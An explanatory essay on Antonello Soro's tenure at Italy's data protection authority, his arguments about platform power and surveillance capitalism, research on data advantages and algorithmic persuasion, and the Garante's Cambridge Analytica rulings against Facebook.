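# Antonello Soro on platform power, big data and surveillance capitalism

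## Who is Antonello Soro, and what powers did his office have?

Antonello Soro (born 1948) is an Italian politician and doctor who headed Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, from 2012 to 2020. The Garante, as it is usually called, is responsible for making sure that companies and public bodies obey the law when they collect and use information about people. In speeches, interviews and books from those years, Soro argued that a handful of platforms had turned control of personal data into economic and political power. (Platforms are companies such as Facebook or Google whose online services connect users, advertisers and other firms.) He wanted privacy law to work alongside competition law and election rules to limit the platforms' power.

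Soro's argument overlaps with the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, her name for an economy that profits by recording, predicting and steering people's behaviour. Soro was a dermatologist who had spent decades in party politics, not a lawyer or a technologist. He made his argument while president of the Garante, a public office with its own powers, so readers need to distinguish the Garante's decisions, which bind companies, from his own opinions.

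### From parliament to the Garante

Soro comes from Orgosolo, in the Sardinian interior. He studied medicine at Cagliari, joined the youth movement of the Christian Democrats in the early 1970s and became mayor of Nuoro in 1979. He later sat on Sardinia's regional council, and in 1994 he entered the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. (An official curriculum vitae, *Antonello Soro* (2015), gives 1996, the year of his second election.) From 2007 to 2009 he led the deputies of the centre-left Democratic Party. His work had touched on privacy at least once before 2012, when, according to the same curriculum vitae, he helped draft a bill on how journalists may use wiretap material.

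On 6 June 2012 the two houses of Parliament elected a new board for the Garante. The Senate chose Augusta Iannini and Licia Califano, and the Chamber chose Giovanna Bianchi Clerici and Soro (Forum Costituzionale, 2012). In July the other three members made Soro president.

The board's seven-year term was due to end in June 2019, and Soro presented his annual speech that May, *L'universo dei dati e la libertà della persona* (2019), as the close of its mandate. But parliament failed to elect a new board. Manancourt (2020), in *"Data Privacy". Intervista ad Antonello Soro*, noted that the handover had slipped from June to December and then to 18 February 2020, a date already in doubt. In *Privacy, parla Antonello Soro. Sfide post Covid*, the commentator Vincenzo Vita wrote that the board was on its fourth extension by June 2020, and blamed the parties for not reaching a deal. Soro, in *Protezione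 dati, emergenza, democrazia* (2020), more diplomatically attributed the delay to a government crisis and then the pandemic. He also complained that for much of this time the law had confined the board to "ordinary administration", meaning routine business, until parliament lifted the limit shortly before he spoke. The Garante still imposed some of its largest fines while the limit was in force. The new board met on 29 July 2020 and unanimously elected a law professor, Pasquale Stanzione, as president, as Blitz Quotidiano reported in *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente*.

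### Four members and a casting vote

The Garante dates from 1997. Each house of parliament elects two of the Garante's four members, and each parliamentarian can vote for only one candidate, which makes it harder for one bloc to take both seats. In 2012 the seats split evenly between Soro and Califano, backed by the Democratic Party, and Iannini and Bianchi Clerici, backed by the centre-right People of Freedom party. The members then elect a president from among themselves. If the vote is tied, the oldest candidate gets the job, according to Manancourt.

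The board makes the office's decisions. A typical one, the *Provvedimento in materia di propaganda elettorale e comunicazione politica* (2019), which set rules for parties' use of personal data in campaigns, opens by recording that all four members were present. So a ban or a fine from these years was not Soro's decision alone, and at least one member backed by the other camp would normally have had to agree to it. But the Privacy Code, Italy's data protection statute, gives the president the deciding vote when the board splits two against two.

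*The Italian Data Protection Authority*, the authority's own description, lists the board's powers, starting with checking how organisations process data and handling complaints. This work included 275 inspections in 2017, according to the annual report *Relazione 2017*. If the Garante finds a breach, it can order specific changes, or restrict or prohibit the processing. A prohibition may hurt a company that depends on data more than a fine would. A law on cyberbullying added a narrower power to order the removal of content that harms a child when the site's operator fails to act. Soro told parliament in *Proteggere i dati per governare la complessità* (2018) that most such content had been removed, and that the hardest cases involved sites outside Europe.

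Parliament and government must also ask the Garante's opinion on legislation that affects personal data, but they need not follow it. Soro's May 2019 speech gives examples of both outcomes. Lawmakers improved the rules on the "citizens' income", a welfare benefit, after hearing the Garante. They resisted him on biometric checks for public employees, and they kept a rule that made telecoms companies store everyone's traffic data for six years, despite what he described as repeated warnings. Parliament was also free to ignore his proposals to change the law on platforms.

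### The neighbouring authorities

Two other Italian bodies also oversee platforms. The AGCM, founded in 1990, enforces competition law by acting against cartels and abuses of a dominant position and by reviewing mergers. It also protects consumers from misleading or aggressive commercial practices. The AGCOM, founded in 1997, regulates telecommunications and the media. During election campaigns it enforces the rules that guarantee parties fair access to broadcasting. Parliament wrote those rules in 2000 with television, radio and newspapers in mind.

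The same service can fall under all three authorities. Suppose a social network advertises itself as free, gathers data on what its users read, and uses that data to sell political advertising. The AGCM examines whether "free" misleads consumers and whether the network has abused its market power. The Garante examines whether the network may lawfully gather the data. The AGCOM deals with the political campaign, as far as its rules apply online.

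In practice the limits of each authority's powers are unclear, and companies have tried to use this as a defence. In one case, the AGCM had imposed a €2 million fine over how companies selected and presented car insurance quotes. The case reached Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione. According to that court's account, the lower administrative court rejected the companies' appeal and saw no need for the AGCM to have involved the Garante, because the link with the privacy notice was only incidental. That reasoning leaves open what should happen when the privacy notice is central to the case, as it often is with social networks. The three authorities published joint recommendations on big data on 10 July 2019, a few weeks after Soro's term should have ended.

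### What changed on 25 May 2018

On that day the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply across the European Union. It also covers companies based elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It regulates profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer or predict a person's traits, preferences or behaviour.

Someone might search for "knee pain", buy running shoes and look up hotels near a half-marathon. Software can guess that she is an injured amateur runner with some money to spend, even though she has told nobody, and that guess then determines which clinics and insurance offers she sees first. Soro uses similarly ordinary examples in *Big data e privacy. La nuova geografia dei poteri* (2017). He mentions a book, a trip, a clinic and an investment, but also two more troubling examples, the choice of whom to hire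 and a political opinion.

The most visible change was in the fines. Under the old Privacy Code, a faulty privacy notice carried a fine of €6,000 to €36,000, and most unlawful processing €10,000 to €120,000. For repeated breaches involving large or especially important databases, the range was €50,000 to €300,000. The Garante could multiply a fine by up to four if the offender was so rich that the normal sum would have no effect, so the maximum for the most serious breaches was €1.2 million. Under the GDPR, fines for failings such as poor security go up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights, the limit is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €2 billion.

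The old Code still governed earlier conduct, so the Garante applied it when it fined Facebook €1 million in June 2019. Its notice *Cambridge Analytica* announced the fine.

The Garante's fines grew fairly soon after the ceilings rose. It had collected €3,776,694 in all of 2017. In his June 2020 speech, Soro reported two fines from the previous year's work, one of over €27 million against the telecoms operator TIM and one of over €11 million against the energy supplier Eni Gas e Luce, both for aggressive telemarketing. The comparison is rough because the 2017 figure counts money collected rather than fines imposed, but the increase is clear. Both companies are Italian, which matters because of the other big change.

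Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. For Facebook's owner, now called Meta, that country is Ireland. An Italian user can still complain to the Garante, but the Irish authority runs the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a vote. The Garante can act alone only in limited circumstances, such as an emergency, when its measures can last three months at most.

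The reform greatly raised the maximum fine and gave Ireland's data protection authority the lead in cases against several of the largest platforms. Soro told Manancourt that this arrangement was "highly controversial and difficult to implement" and that European procedures were often too slow for life online. But he also defended it for letting people turn to the authority nearest to them while the regulators coordinated their enforcement.

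### The objection to a politician in the post

Soro's appointment drew criticism over both the board's qualifications and the way parliament chose it. In June 2012 the news site Blitz Quotidiano quoted the Privacy Code's requirement that board members be independent and have recognised expertise in law or computing, with both fields represented. It judged that only Califano, a professor of constitutional law, and Iannini, a magistrate, met the standard. Bianchi Clerici was a journalist, and Soro was an "esteemed dermatologist". The trade association IAPP (2012) cited complaints that parliament had held no public discussion of the candidates. Blitz Quotidiano reported that two parties, Italia dei Valori and the Radicals, boycotted the Chamber's vote as a carve-up. According to VareseNews' *Napolitano non firmi il decreto di nomina dell'Agcom* (2012), a group called the Open Media Coalition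 asked President Giorgio Napolitano not to sign the appointments.

In parliament's defence, both houses had collected CVs from parties, associations and citizens, and had made them available to members before the vote. But the critics seem to have been right under the wording of the law, because these professions suggest that nobody on the board came from computing. A 2018 decree has since required an open call for candidates and proven experience in data protection.

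In April 2019 the Garante fined the association behind Rousseau, the online voting platform of the populist Five Star Movement, €50,000 for weak security. It was Italy's first fine under the GDPR, according to DLA Piper's *First GDPR fine issued in Italy* (2019). The association accused Soro, a former Democratic Party lawmaker, of bias, and the authority answered that its record was bipartisan, the Associated Press (2019) reported. That answer is weaker than it sounds, because the board was split between the Democratic Party and the centre-right in 2012, and Five Star, which entered parliament only in 2013, had chosen none of its members. A better reply is that the platform had suffered a data breach, and the authority had already fined it €32,000 the year before and set a deadline for repairs.

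Vita, himself a former Democratic Party senator, judged in 2020 that the Garante had done well and was ending its mandate with dignity. Having a law professor, Stanzione, as the next chair did not end the criticism. According to Gagliardi's *Report case, Schlein and Conte*, opposition leaders later demanded that his whole board go, amid accusations that it was too close to politics, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni replied that the Democratic Party and Five Star had chosen it. One member, Guido Scorza, resigned while Rome prosecutors were investigating the entire board for alleged embezzlement and bribery. He denied any responsibility but thought the authority needed credibility, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*. This suggests that the problem has more to do with how parliament fills these seats than with Soro's medical degree.

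### His speeches and books

Soro's ideas are spread over many occasions, and he reused phrases freely. These are the main texts, by date:

- **30 January 2017:** *Big data e privacy. La nuova geografia dei poteri*, a conference speech about the knowledge that a few companies have amassed and its effect on the authority of states.
- **10 July 2018:** *Proteggere i dati per governare la complessità*, his first annual report to parliament after the GDPR took effect, about what the new rules could change.
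- **January 2019:** *Giornata europea della protezione dei dati personali 2019*, a speech for European Data Protection Day, mostly about surveillance by states and China's "social credit" scheme.
- **7 May 2019:** *L'universo dei dati e la libertà della persona*, the intended farewell, which looks back over the whole mandate. The phrase "surveillance capitalism" occurs in it, oddly enough in a passage about China.
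- **November 2019:** *Democrazia e potere dei dati*, a book of 190 pages written with Federica Resta's collaboration. Fabozzi (2019), in *La pigrizia dei sorvegliati*, a review for the newspaper *il manifesto*, places at its centre the everyday habit of giving data away without much thought.
- **23 June 2020:** *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia*, the actual farewell, about the pandemic and the sudden move of work, school and courts online.

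Two earlier books, *Liberi e connessi* (2016) and *Persone in rete* (2018), deal with freedom online and with personal data as an object of both power and rights. Soro speaks for himself in his books, but the annual reports are speeches he gave to parliament as the authority's president, and "we" in them usually means the board.

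## Why did he think that control of data gives companies political power?

Soro gave the fullest version of his argument in January 2017, a year before the Cambridge Analytica affair made political profiling front-page news. He started from the collection of customers' data, which looks merely commercial, and concluded that a few unelected companies were doing part of the work of governments.

### From collecting data to governing

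Phones, sensors and online services record much of what people do. Soro thought that only a company with a very large stock of these records can run the most sophisticated analyses. Banks, insurers and public bodies want to exploit data too, but few can match the largest platforms. Companies trying to compete with those platforms often have to rent cloud servers from them or sell through their app stores.

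A company that can predict what its customers want can also steer them, by catering to their tastes while favouring one choice over another. Soro thought the same techniques would work in politics. Campaigns could follow online conversations, work out which subjects matter to each type of user, and write messages to match. Voters would then get propaganda fitted to their profiles instead of a programme addressed to everyone. He thought this did far more damage to the traditional rules of politics than fake news.

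Soro argued that people come to depend on services that seem free and helpful, and that governments become dependent too. In his account, states lose some of their ability to understand the societies they govern because the companies have better information, which health and education services may come to need. He conceded that technology had not caused the crisis of the state by itself, only accelerated it. The result, he thought, was a form of power that existed alongside public authority and almost overwhelmed it, but was harder to see and not accountable to voters.

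He illustrated this last step with recent cases. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger all its customers, and the FBI eventually unlocked the phone with outside help. For a privacy regulator, Soro was surprisingly unenthusiastic about Apple's refusal. He called it an "apparent" defence of customers' privacy and said that Apple drew strength from its store of encrypted data. The example doesn't fit his argument very well, because Apple's strength came from designing a phone that it could not easily open, not from knowing what was inside.

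Google's attempt to counter radicalisation is a better example, because the company used what it could infer about people to try to change their minds. It offered those at risk of being drawn into extremism material meant to dissuade them from violence. Soro called this a "re-educational" function, typical of a public authority.

His other example was delisting. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, people have been able to ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. The company then weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, much as a court would. But Google was given this role by the court and did not acquire it through its mastery of data, and anyone it turns down can go to the Garante or to a judge. Soro thought it "certainly positive" that platforms were taking on such responsibilities, but he was troubled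 that they were becoming irreplaceable.

Soro described this as a "competition of powers" between companies and states. Nearly a decade later, in *L'epoca degli imperi digitali*, the jurist Cassese (2026) described something closer to a merger of the two. He opened with President Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, when Elon Musk accompanied the president, and called the mixing of public and private power "not entirely new". If Cassese is right, companies may gain political power by working with a government as well as by displacing one.

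### Oligopolies and the "Internet of Me"

By July 2018 Soro was putting more of the blame on governments. He told parliament that they had underestimated the risks of leaving the internet unregulated, and so the big platforms had written the rules themselves. The platforms had also bought or merged with other companies until only a few giants remained. In his view, these oligopolies could now steer the social and cultural outlook of several billion people, as well as what they bought. He objected in particular to the idea that software protocols and terms of service, which users cannot negotiate, should determine people's rights online.

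In the same speech he argued that this steering works through personalisation. A traditional newspaper or television channel gives everyone the same content, but a platform earns more the longer each user stays, so its software selects whatever resembles that person's earlier activity. Soro borrowed the phrase "Internet of Me", which refers to personalised content delivered through everyday objects that learn from their owners. He called it almost a contradiction in terms, because the internet ought to be the world outside the user but becomes the part of that world that confirms what the user already thinks.

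Soro (2019) said in *Relazione annuale 2018 del Presidente dell'Autorità Garante*, a published text of his May 2019 speech, that algorithms favour content that unites people against a convenient enemy, and so push them towards extremes. He argued that sovereignty had once rested on the exclusive right to use force and now rested on command of computing power. In June 2020 he said that the platforms steer thought "even before conquering the market", because they own the main social infrastructure and decide what is more or less visible on it.

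The 2017 argument depends heavily on detailed knowledge of individuals. To prove the 2020 version, one would only need to show that a company controls what people see, which it could do without knowing much about any of them.

### Extractive capitalism and surveillance capitalism

In 2018 Soro called personal data the raw material of a new "extractive capitalism", fed by fragments of people's lives. The phrase resembles Zuboff's surveillance capitalism, but her theory is more specific. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) she argues that companies such as Google collect more data than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell these predictions to advertisers and other businesses. The companies also have a motive to influence behaviour, because the surest way to predict an action is to help bring it about. One of her examples is Pokémon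 Go, a phone game that sent players to real places, including shops and restaurants that had paid to attract them.

Zuboff thinks surveillance capitalism differs from older forms of capitalism because it draws on private experience. Il Bene Comune's *Il capitalismo della sorveglianza* (2020) describes earlier capitalism as based in factories and offices, and surveillance capitalism as present in people's homes and cities.

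Soro says much less than Zuboff about the sale of predictions and is more interested in the unequal relationship between those who give up data and those who use it. In May 2019 he applied "extractive accumulation" to both the United States and China, whose companies had profited from weak privacy rules, but he kept "surveillance capitalism" for China alone. Zuboff's book gives some basis for this, because it also discusses China's social credit plans as a case where the state takes over tools that companies developed. Still, Soro's concerns about the two situations were nearly opposite, since he complained that Western platforms escaped the state and feared that Chinese ones served it.

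### What he got wrong about China

In January 2019 Soro said that China's Social Credit System was still voluntary but would become compulsory in 2020. Each citizen would receive a score based on purchases, acquaintances and online posts. A low score would shut people out of credit, insurance, some professions and even welfare. He called this a "life by points" and saw it as the beginning of a digital totalitarianism.

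No such national score appeared. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021), a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes a fragmented collection of databases, blacklists and local schemes, aimed mostly at companies. Some of it resembled what Soro described. The city of Rongcheng started residents at 1,000 points and added or deducted points for their conduct. Courts kept blacklists of people who had failed to obey judgments, usually by not paying a debt, and barred them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. But the shopping habits in his account sound more like Sesame Credit, an optional commercial rating from Alibaba's affiliate Ant, than anything the government ran.

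Many Western journalists and politicians made the same mistake at the time. The Chinese state does watch its citizens closely, and Soro's claim that it could obtain personal data from the country's internet companies for vague security reasons was better founded. He had this in mind in 2020 too, when he told Manancourt that TikTok needed extra scrutiny because it came from China. But his most vivid example of where uncontrolled data collection leads was the point-scoring system, and the system he described largely did not exist.

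### Does more data keep rivals out?

Soro expected the leading companies' advantage to grow because more data would improve their analysis, which would attract more users. Economists have tested this most closely in web search, where each query and click can help improve later results.

Evidence from search engines gives him some support. In *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, Klein and colleagues (2023) kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. The gap between the two came from less popular searches, where a small company has few past examples to learn from. This helps explain why scale still matters once every search engine can answer common queries. In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly.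 He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and he treated this as a real barrier to competition.

Other studies found that extra data add little. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found no clear effect on the accuracy of search results when Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing began deleting search records sooner. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) examined Amazon's sales forecasts. A longer sales history for a product improved its forecast, but data on more products in the same category did not. Some of the team worked for Amazon, but the result is plausible, since data on other products may add little to a forecast already based on years of a product's own sales.

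People also stay with Google for simpler reasons. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with American desktop users. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But 33% of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. Many people whose default the researchers changed to Bing never changed it back. The team estimated that giving Bing access to Google's click and query data would change market shares only slightly.

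Data therefore give large companies an advantage, but its size varies a good deal by task, and habit and default settings reinforce it. The advantage does not protect them against every newcomer. ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users without a search engine's store of past queries, and Mehta acknowledged in September 2025 that generative AI had changed the course of the Google case. Soro was probably right that data help a dominant company stay dominant, but he overstated how much of its dominance they explain.

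### Can profiles change people's minds?

The political part of the argument depends on the companies, or their customers, being able to shift opinions, and not just on a market advantage. The best recent evidence for this comes from the ordering of social media feeds.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, as Republicans tended to, and about seven points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky favourably. Switching the algorithm off did not produce the reverse effect, apparently in part because it had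 led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

Another experiment on X did change that hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Showing people fewer posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hatred warmed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled their feelings by a similar amount. The change was small, but the researchers compared it to about three years of normal change in American attitudes.

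By contrast, political attitudes hardly changed in an earlier and larger study by Guess and colleagues (2023), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They gave more than 20,000 users each of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, and those users spent less time on the platforms. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had temporarily changed its normal algorithm during the experiment to reduce misinformation, which makes the comparison less informative. The asymmetry on X also suggests that switching an algorithm off may reveal little about how it had already affected people.

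None of this shows that a detailed personal profile makes a political message more convincing, and most tests have found that it helps little. In the largest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and giving it the right instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, which tended to be less accurate.

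AI persuasion itself can be strong. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of traditional campaign adverts. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around ten points. The researchers paid people to hold these conversations, and a campaign would still have to get people to do so.

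Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did find a benefit from personal information. Their 900 participants debated either another person or the AI model GPT-4, and some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing people closer to its position than a human opponent did when it had those details, but no clear advantage without them. The two results are hard to reconcile, but I'd put more weight on the other experiment because it was more than eighty times larger.

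For ordinary political adverts, Tappin and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* that choosing the best advert for each type of person could beat other strategies by 70% or more. But the gain appeared mainly on one of the two issues they tested, and matching adverts to more than one personal characteristic did not improve the result further. A campaign that knows which party someone supports may therefore gain little from the thousands of other details that worried Soro.

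Targeted messages can harm public debate even if they change nobody's vote. If a party makes one promise to pensioners and another to students, neither group can easily compare the two. Bertoldi (2026), in *Profilazione e micro-targeting a scopo politico-elettorale nella prospettiva del diritto costituzionale*, therefore asks how profiling affects the integrity of public debate as well as the free exercise of the vote.

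### The quarrel over Zuboff

Zuboff's critics have raised similar doubts about her theory. Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), thinks she believes too much of what technology companies tell advertisers about their power to persuade. In his view, the companies are powerful mainly because they are monopolies. They can decide which search result comes first, buy competitors and lobby governments without controlling anyone's mind.

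Zuboff partly answers this in her book, where she argues that breaking up a large surveillance company would leave several smaller ones doing the same thing. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition alone will protect privacy, but it does not show that the persuasion works. For that she can point to experiments such as *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond and colleagues, 2012). On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, Facebook showed users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already done so. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes. The effect on each person was tiny, but Facebook reached 61 million people in a day, which very few organisations can do.

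In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), Evgeny Morozov objects from the left that Zuboff wrongly treats surveillance as a break with normal capitalism, because companies are seeking profit and control as they always have. A defender could answer that these motives can still produce a new kind of harm, which privacy law has to deal with whatever its origin.

These criticisms apply less to Soro than to Zuboff, because his argument never rested only on companies' ability to persuade people. In 2018 he described oligopolies that wrote their own rules, an account close to Doctorow's that would hold even if targeted advertising barely worked.

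### After he left office

Soro returned to the subject in a preface to *Privacy 2030*, published after his term ended in 2020. In the book, Christian D'Cunha wrote down the ideas of his colleague Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who had died in 2019. Soro's preface credits Zuboff with the term "surveillance capitalism". He now uses it alongside "extractive" capitalism to describe uncontrolled power that exploits people's most private information, and no longer ties it to China.

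His diagnosis had not otherwise changed, but he sounded more hopeful about the law. In 2017 he had said that democracies looked weaker. In the preface he recalls how heavily private companies lobbied over the GDPR and says that they failed to bend it. He also credits data protection with redistributing some of the power that comes from information. The preface was a tribute to a friend who had helped to write the regulation, which may partly explain the change of tone.

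His successor, Stanzione, applied the same theme to relations between states. In July 2026 he told parliament that artificial intelligence was the "new infrastructure of power" and the main ground of geopolitical competition, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. He warned that democracies were at a disadvantage against autocracies in the information war because they could not allow algorithmic manipulation without betraying themselves.

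## What did the Garante do to Facebook over Cambridge Analytica?

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality test. The Garante then investigated what Facebook had done with Italians' data. It issued a ban in January 2019 and fined Facebook €1 million that June. It also objected to two features that Facebook itself had built for Italian voters.

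### How a personality test reached people who never took it

The test was an app called Thisisyourdigitallife, which Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran through his company GSR. People signed in to the app with their Facebook accounts, using a function called Facebook login, and Facebook then passed information from those accounts to the app. Facebook's rules at the time also allowed an app to request information about the user's friends, such as the pages they had "liked". The friends did not have to install anything, and nobody asked their permission.

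People who took Kogan's test supplied both their answers and their likes, so a statistical model could learn which likes went with which personality traits. Kogan needed their friends' data because the model could then guess the friends' personalities from likes alone, even if they had never seen the test. About 300,000 people worldwide installed the app, and Facebook eventually estimated that it had exposed data on up to 87 million.

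GSR passed part of this material to SCL Group, Cambridge Analytica's parent company. The misuse came to light in December 2015. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded that Facebook had not checked apps properly and had then done too little to ensure that those holding the data deleted it. Facebook did not suspend SCL until 2018, according to a blog post on the regulator's findings, *Scandalo dati, sanzione per Facebook in Regno Unito* (2018). Facebook had already cut off most apps' access to friends' data in 2015, so the method no longer worked by then.

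### Soro's iceberg

On 21 March 2018, a few days after the story broke, Soro told the TV channel Sky TG24 that it raised "an extremely high alarm", ANSA reported. He said that Facebook had enough users to affect the development of humanity, and that if someone used it to influence the behaviour of large numbers of them by sending them selected information, this changed the nature of democracy. He had been making this argument since 2017, and he applied it to Cambridge Analytica before any regulator had established the facts of the case.

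Another authority, AGCOM, had asked Facebook the day before about third parties' use of data analysis in political communication. Stephen Deadman, a Facebook privacy executive, said the company welcomed the chance to answer. Buttarelli was more cautious than Soro, saying it was not his role to investigate what had happened to Italian users' data. He pointed out that Facebook's system worked globally, with no national approach.

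By July, Soro was calling the affair the tip of a much larger iceberg. He told parliament that Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive had claimed in 2016 to hold 4,000 to 5,000 data points on every American adult, and had said that his method had been used in more than 200 elections around the world. Soro attributed these claims to the executive but did not question them, and they made the firm sound powerful.

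In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to a parliamentary committee on what her staff had found in the companies' files. She thought the claim of 5,000 data points per person might have been exaggerated. Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and some of its own staff doubted how reliable the results were. She also found that it had not worked on the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, although newspapers had often reported that it had.

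The figure of 200 elections is doubtful because Cambridge Analytica was founded only in 2013, and Kogan began collecting the Facebook data in 2014. Most of those campaigns, if they took place, must have been older SCL work that did not involve profiling Facebook users.

Soro's claim that the case was part of a wider problem was better supported, at least on access to data. Kogan's app had used a feature open to other developers, and by September 2019 Facebook's review had led it to suspend tens of thousands of apps, though not all of them had misused data. Soro also told parliament about a broader problem in online advertising, which would be serious even if Cambridge Analytica had changed no votes. He said the regulators' first inquiries had found that online advertising sent users' data to countless third parties, mostly without the users' knowledge.

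### The ban of January 2019

The Garante finished its fact-finding with a decision of 10 January 2019. It found that Facebook had given Italians' data to the app without adequately informing them or obtaining specific consent, and it banned further processing of those data. The ban was much narrower than some accounts suggest, since a ban on handling all Italian users' data would have shut Facebook down in Italy. For the app's data, it came years after the damage was done.

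It probably mattered more for the election features, which the Garante had come across during the same inquiry. Before the March 2018 general election, Facebook offered Italians a product called "Candidati" ("Candidates"). Voters entered an address and got information about the candidates in their district and their programmes. Facebook told the Garante that it did not record users' political leanings. But it kept the log files for 90 days and then extracted what it called "aggregate matrixes", without specifying what these contained. On election day it also showed users a message inviting them to share whether they had voted and say why voting mattered, much like the American reminder of 2010.

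The Garante explained in *Cambridge Analytica*, its notice of the decision, that a company may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not then use them for something incompatible. Facebook's data policy mentioned neither feature. Facebook's only legal basis was the general consent people gave when they joined, after reading inadequate information. The Garante thought this especially serious because the data could reveal political opinions, which the law protects more strictly than most other information.

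In a later decision, the *Provvedimento del 21 dicembre 2022*, the Garante explained more fully why it treats "I voted" as a political opinion, even though it doesn't reveal which party the person chose. The Italian constitution calls voting a civic duty, but since 1993 nobody has faced a penalty for staying at home. Not voting can therefore be a protest, and analysts routinely read turnout as a measure of discontent. In a referendum to repeal a law, staying at home can also decide the result, because the vote is invalid if fewer than half the electorate take part.

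Facebook could reasonably defend showing the message by saying that reminders help democracy and that people chose what to share. Neither point explains why the company needed to keep the data afterwards.

### From €52,000 to €1 million

In March 2019 the Garante formally charged Facebook with failing to inform users, failing to obtain their consent, and failing to reply adequately to the Garante's requests for information and documents. Facebook paid €52,000 to close the charges.

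The €52,000 total follows from Italy's general law on administrative penalties, which usually lets an offender end a case by paying twice the minimum fine or a third of the maximum, whichever is lower. That came to €12,000 for the missing information, €20,000 for the missing consent and €20,000 for the inadequate reply. Facebook's size did not affect the calculation, so a small Italian company would have paid the same.

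The old Privacy Code treated breaches involving an especially large or important database as a separate offence, which could not be settled with a reduced payment. The Garante decided that Facebook's failures over information and consent amounted to this offence, and on 14 June it imposed a further €1 million fine, which it announced two weeks later in *Cambridge Analytica*. The fine was close to the old Code's limit. It was also well above the ordinary range, so the Garante must have multiplied it because Facebook was rich.

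Apa and Curreli (2019), in *Italian DPA issues EUR 1 million fines against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica*, report that the Garante's order considered the database significant because it held up-to-date information on a representative part of the Italian population. The Garante also took into account Facebook's wealth and its compliance with the January decision.

The old Code applied because the events predated the GDPR. This kept the fine low but allowed the Garante to decide the case itself instead of leaving it to the Irish authority. The Garante did send the January decision to that authority. It argued that it had jurisdiction because Facebook Ireland had aimed its service at Italians and operated through an Italian subsidiary that sold advertising space.

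### Whose friends were they?

According to the Garante, 57 Italians installed the app, which then acquired data on 214,077 other Italians. Apa and Curreli describe the larger group as the Facebook contacts of the 57. That would mean each installer had, on average, at least about 3,756 Italian contacts. Worldwide, the app reached about 290 people per installer.

The two Italian figures add up to 214,134, the number of Italian users that Facebook had estimated in April 2018 might be affected. In Australia, 53 people had installed the app and Facebook estimated that about 311,000 were affected. That is nearly 5,900 per installer, but Facebook allows nobody more than 5,000 friends, so the Australian total must have included friends of people who had installed the app in other countries. The Italian total very probably did too, which means that Italians could have lost control of their data because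 a friend abroad had installed the app. The Garante's notice is consistent with this explanation, since it does not describe all 214,077 as friends of the 57.

Accounts also differ on whether Cambridge Analytica received the Italian data. Apa and Curreli wrote that it did, but the Garante said in both January and June that it did not, and ANSA and other news organisations repeated this. The Garante's version is much more likely to be right, because SCL wanted Kogan's data for American campaigns and Facebook maintained that he had passed on information only about Americans. In their summary, the lawyers seem to have treated the app and Cambridge Analytica as one recipient.

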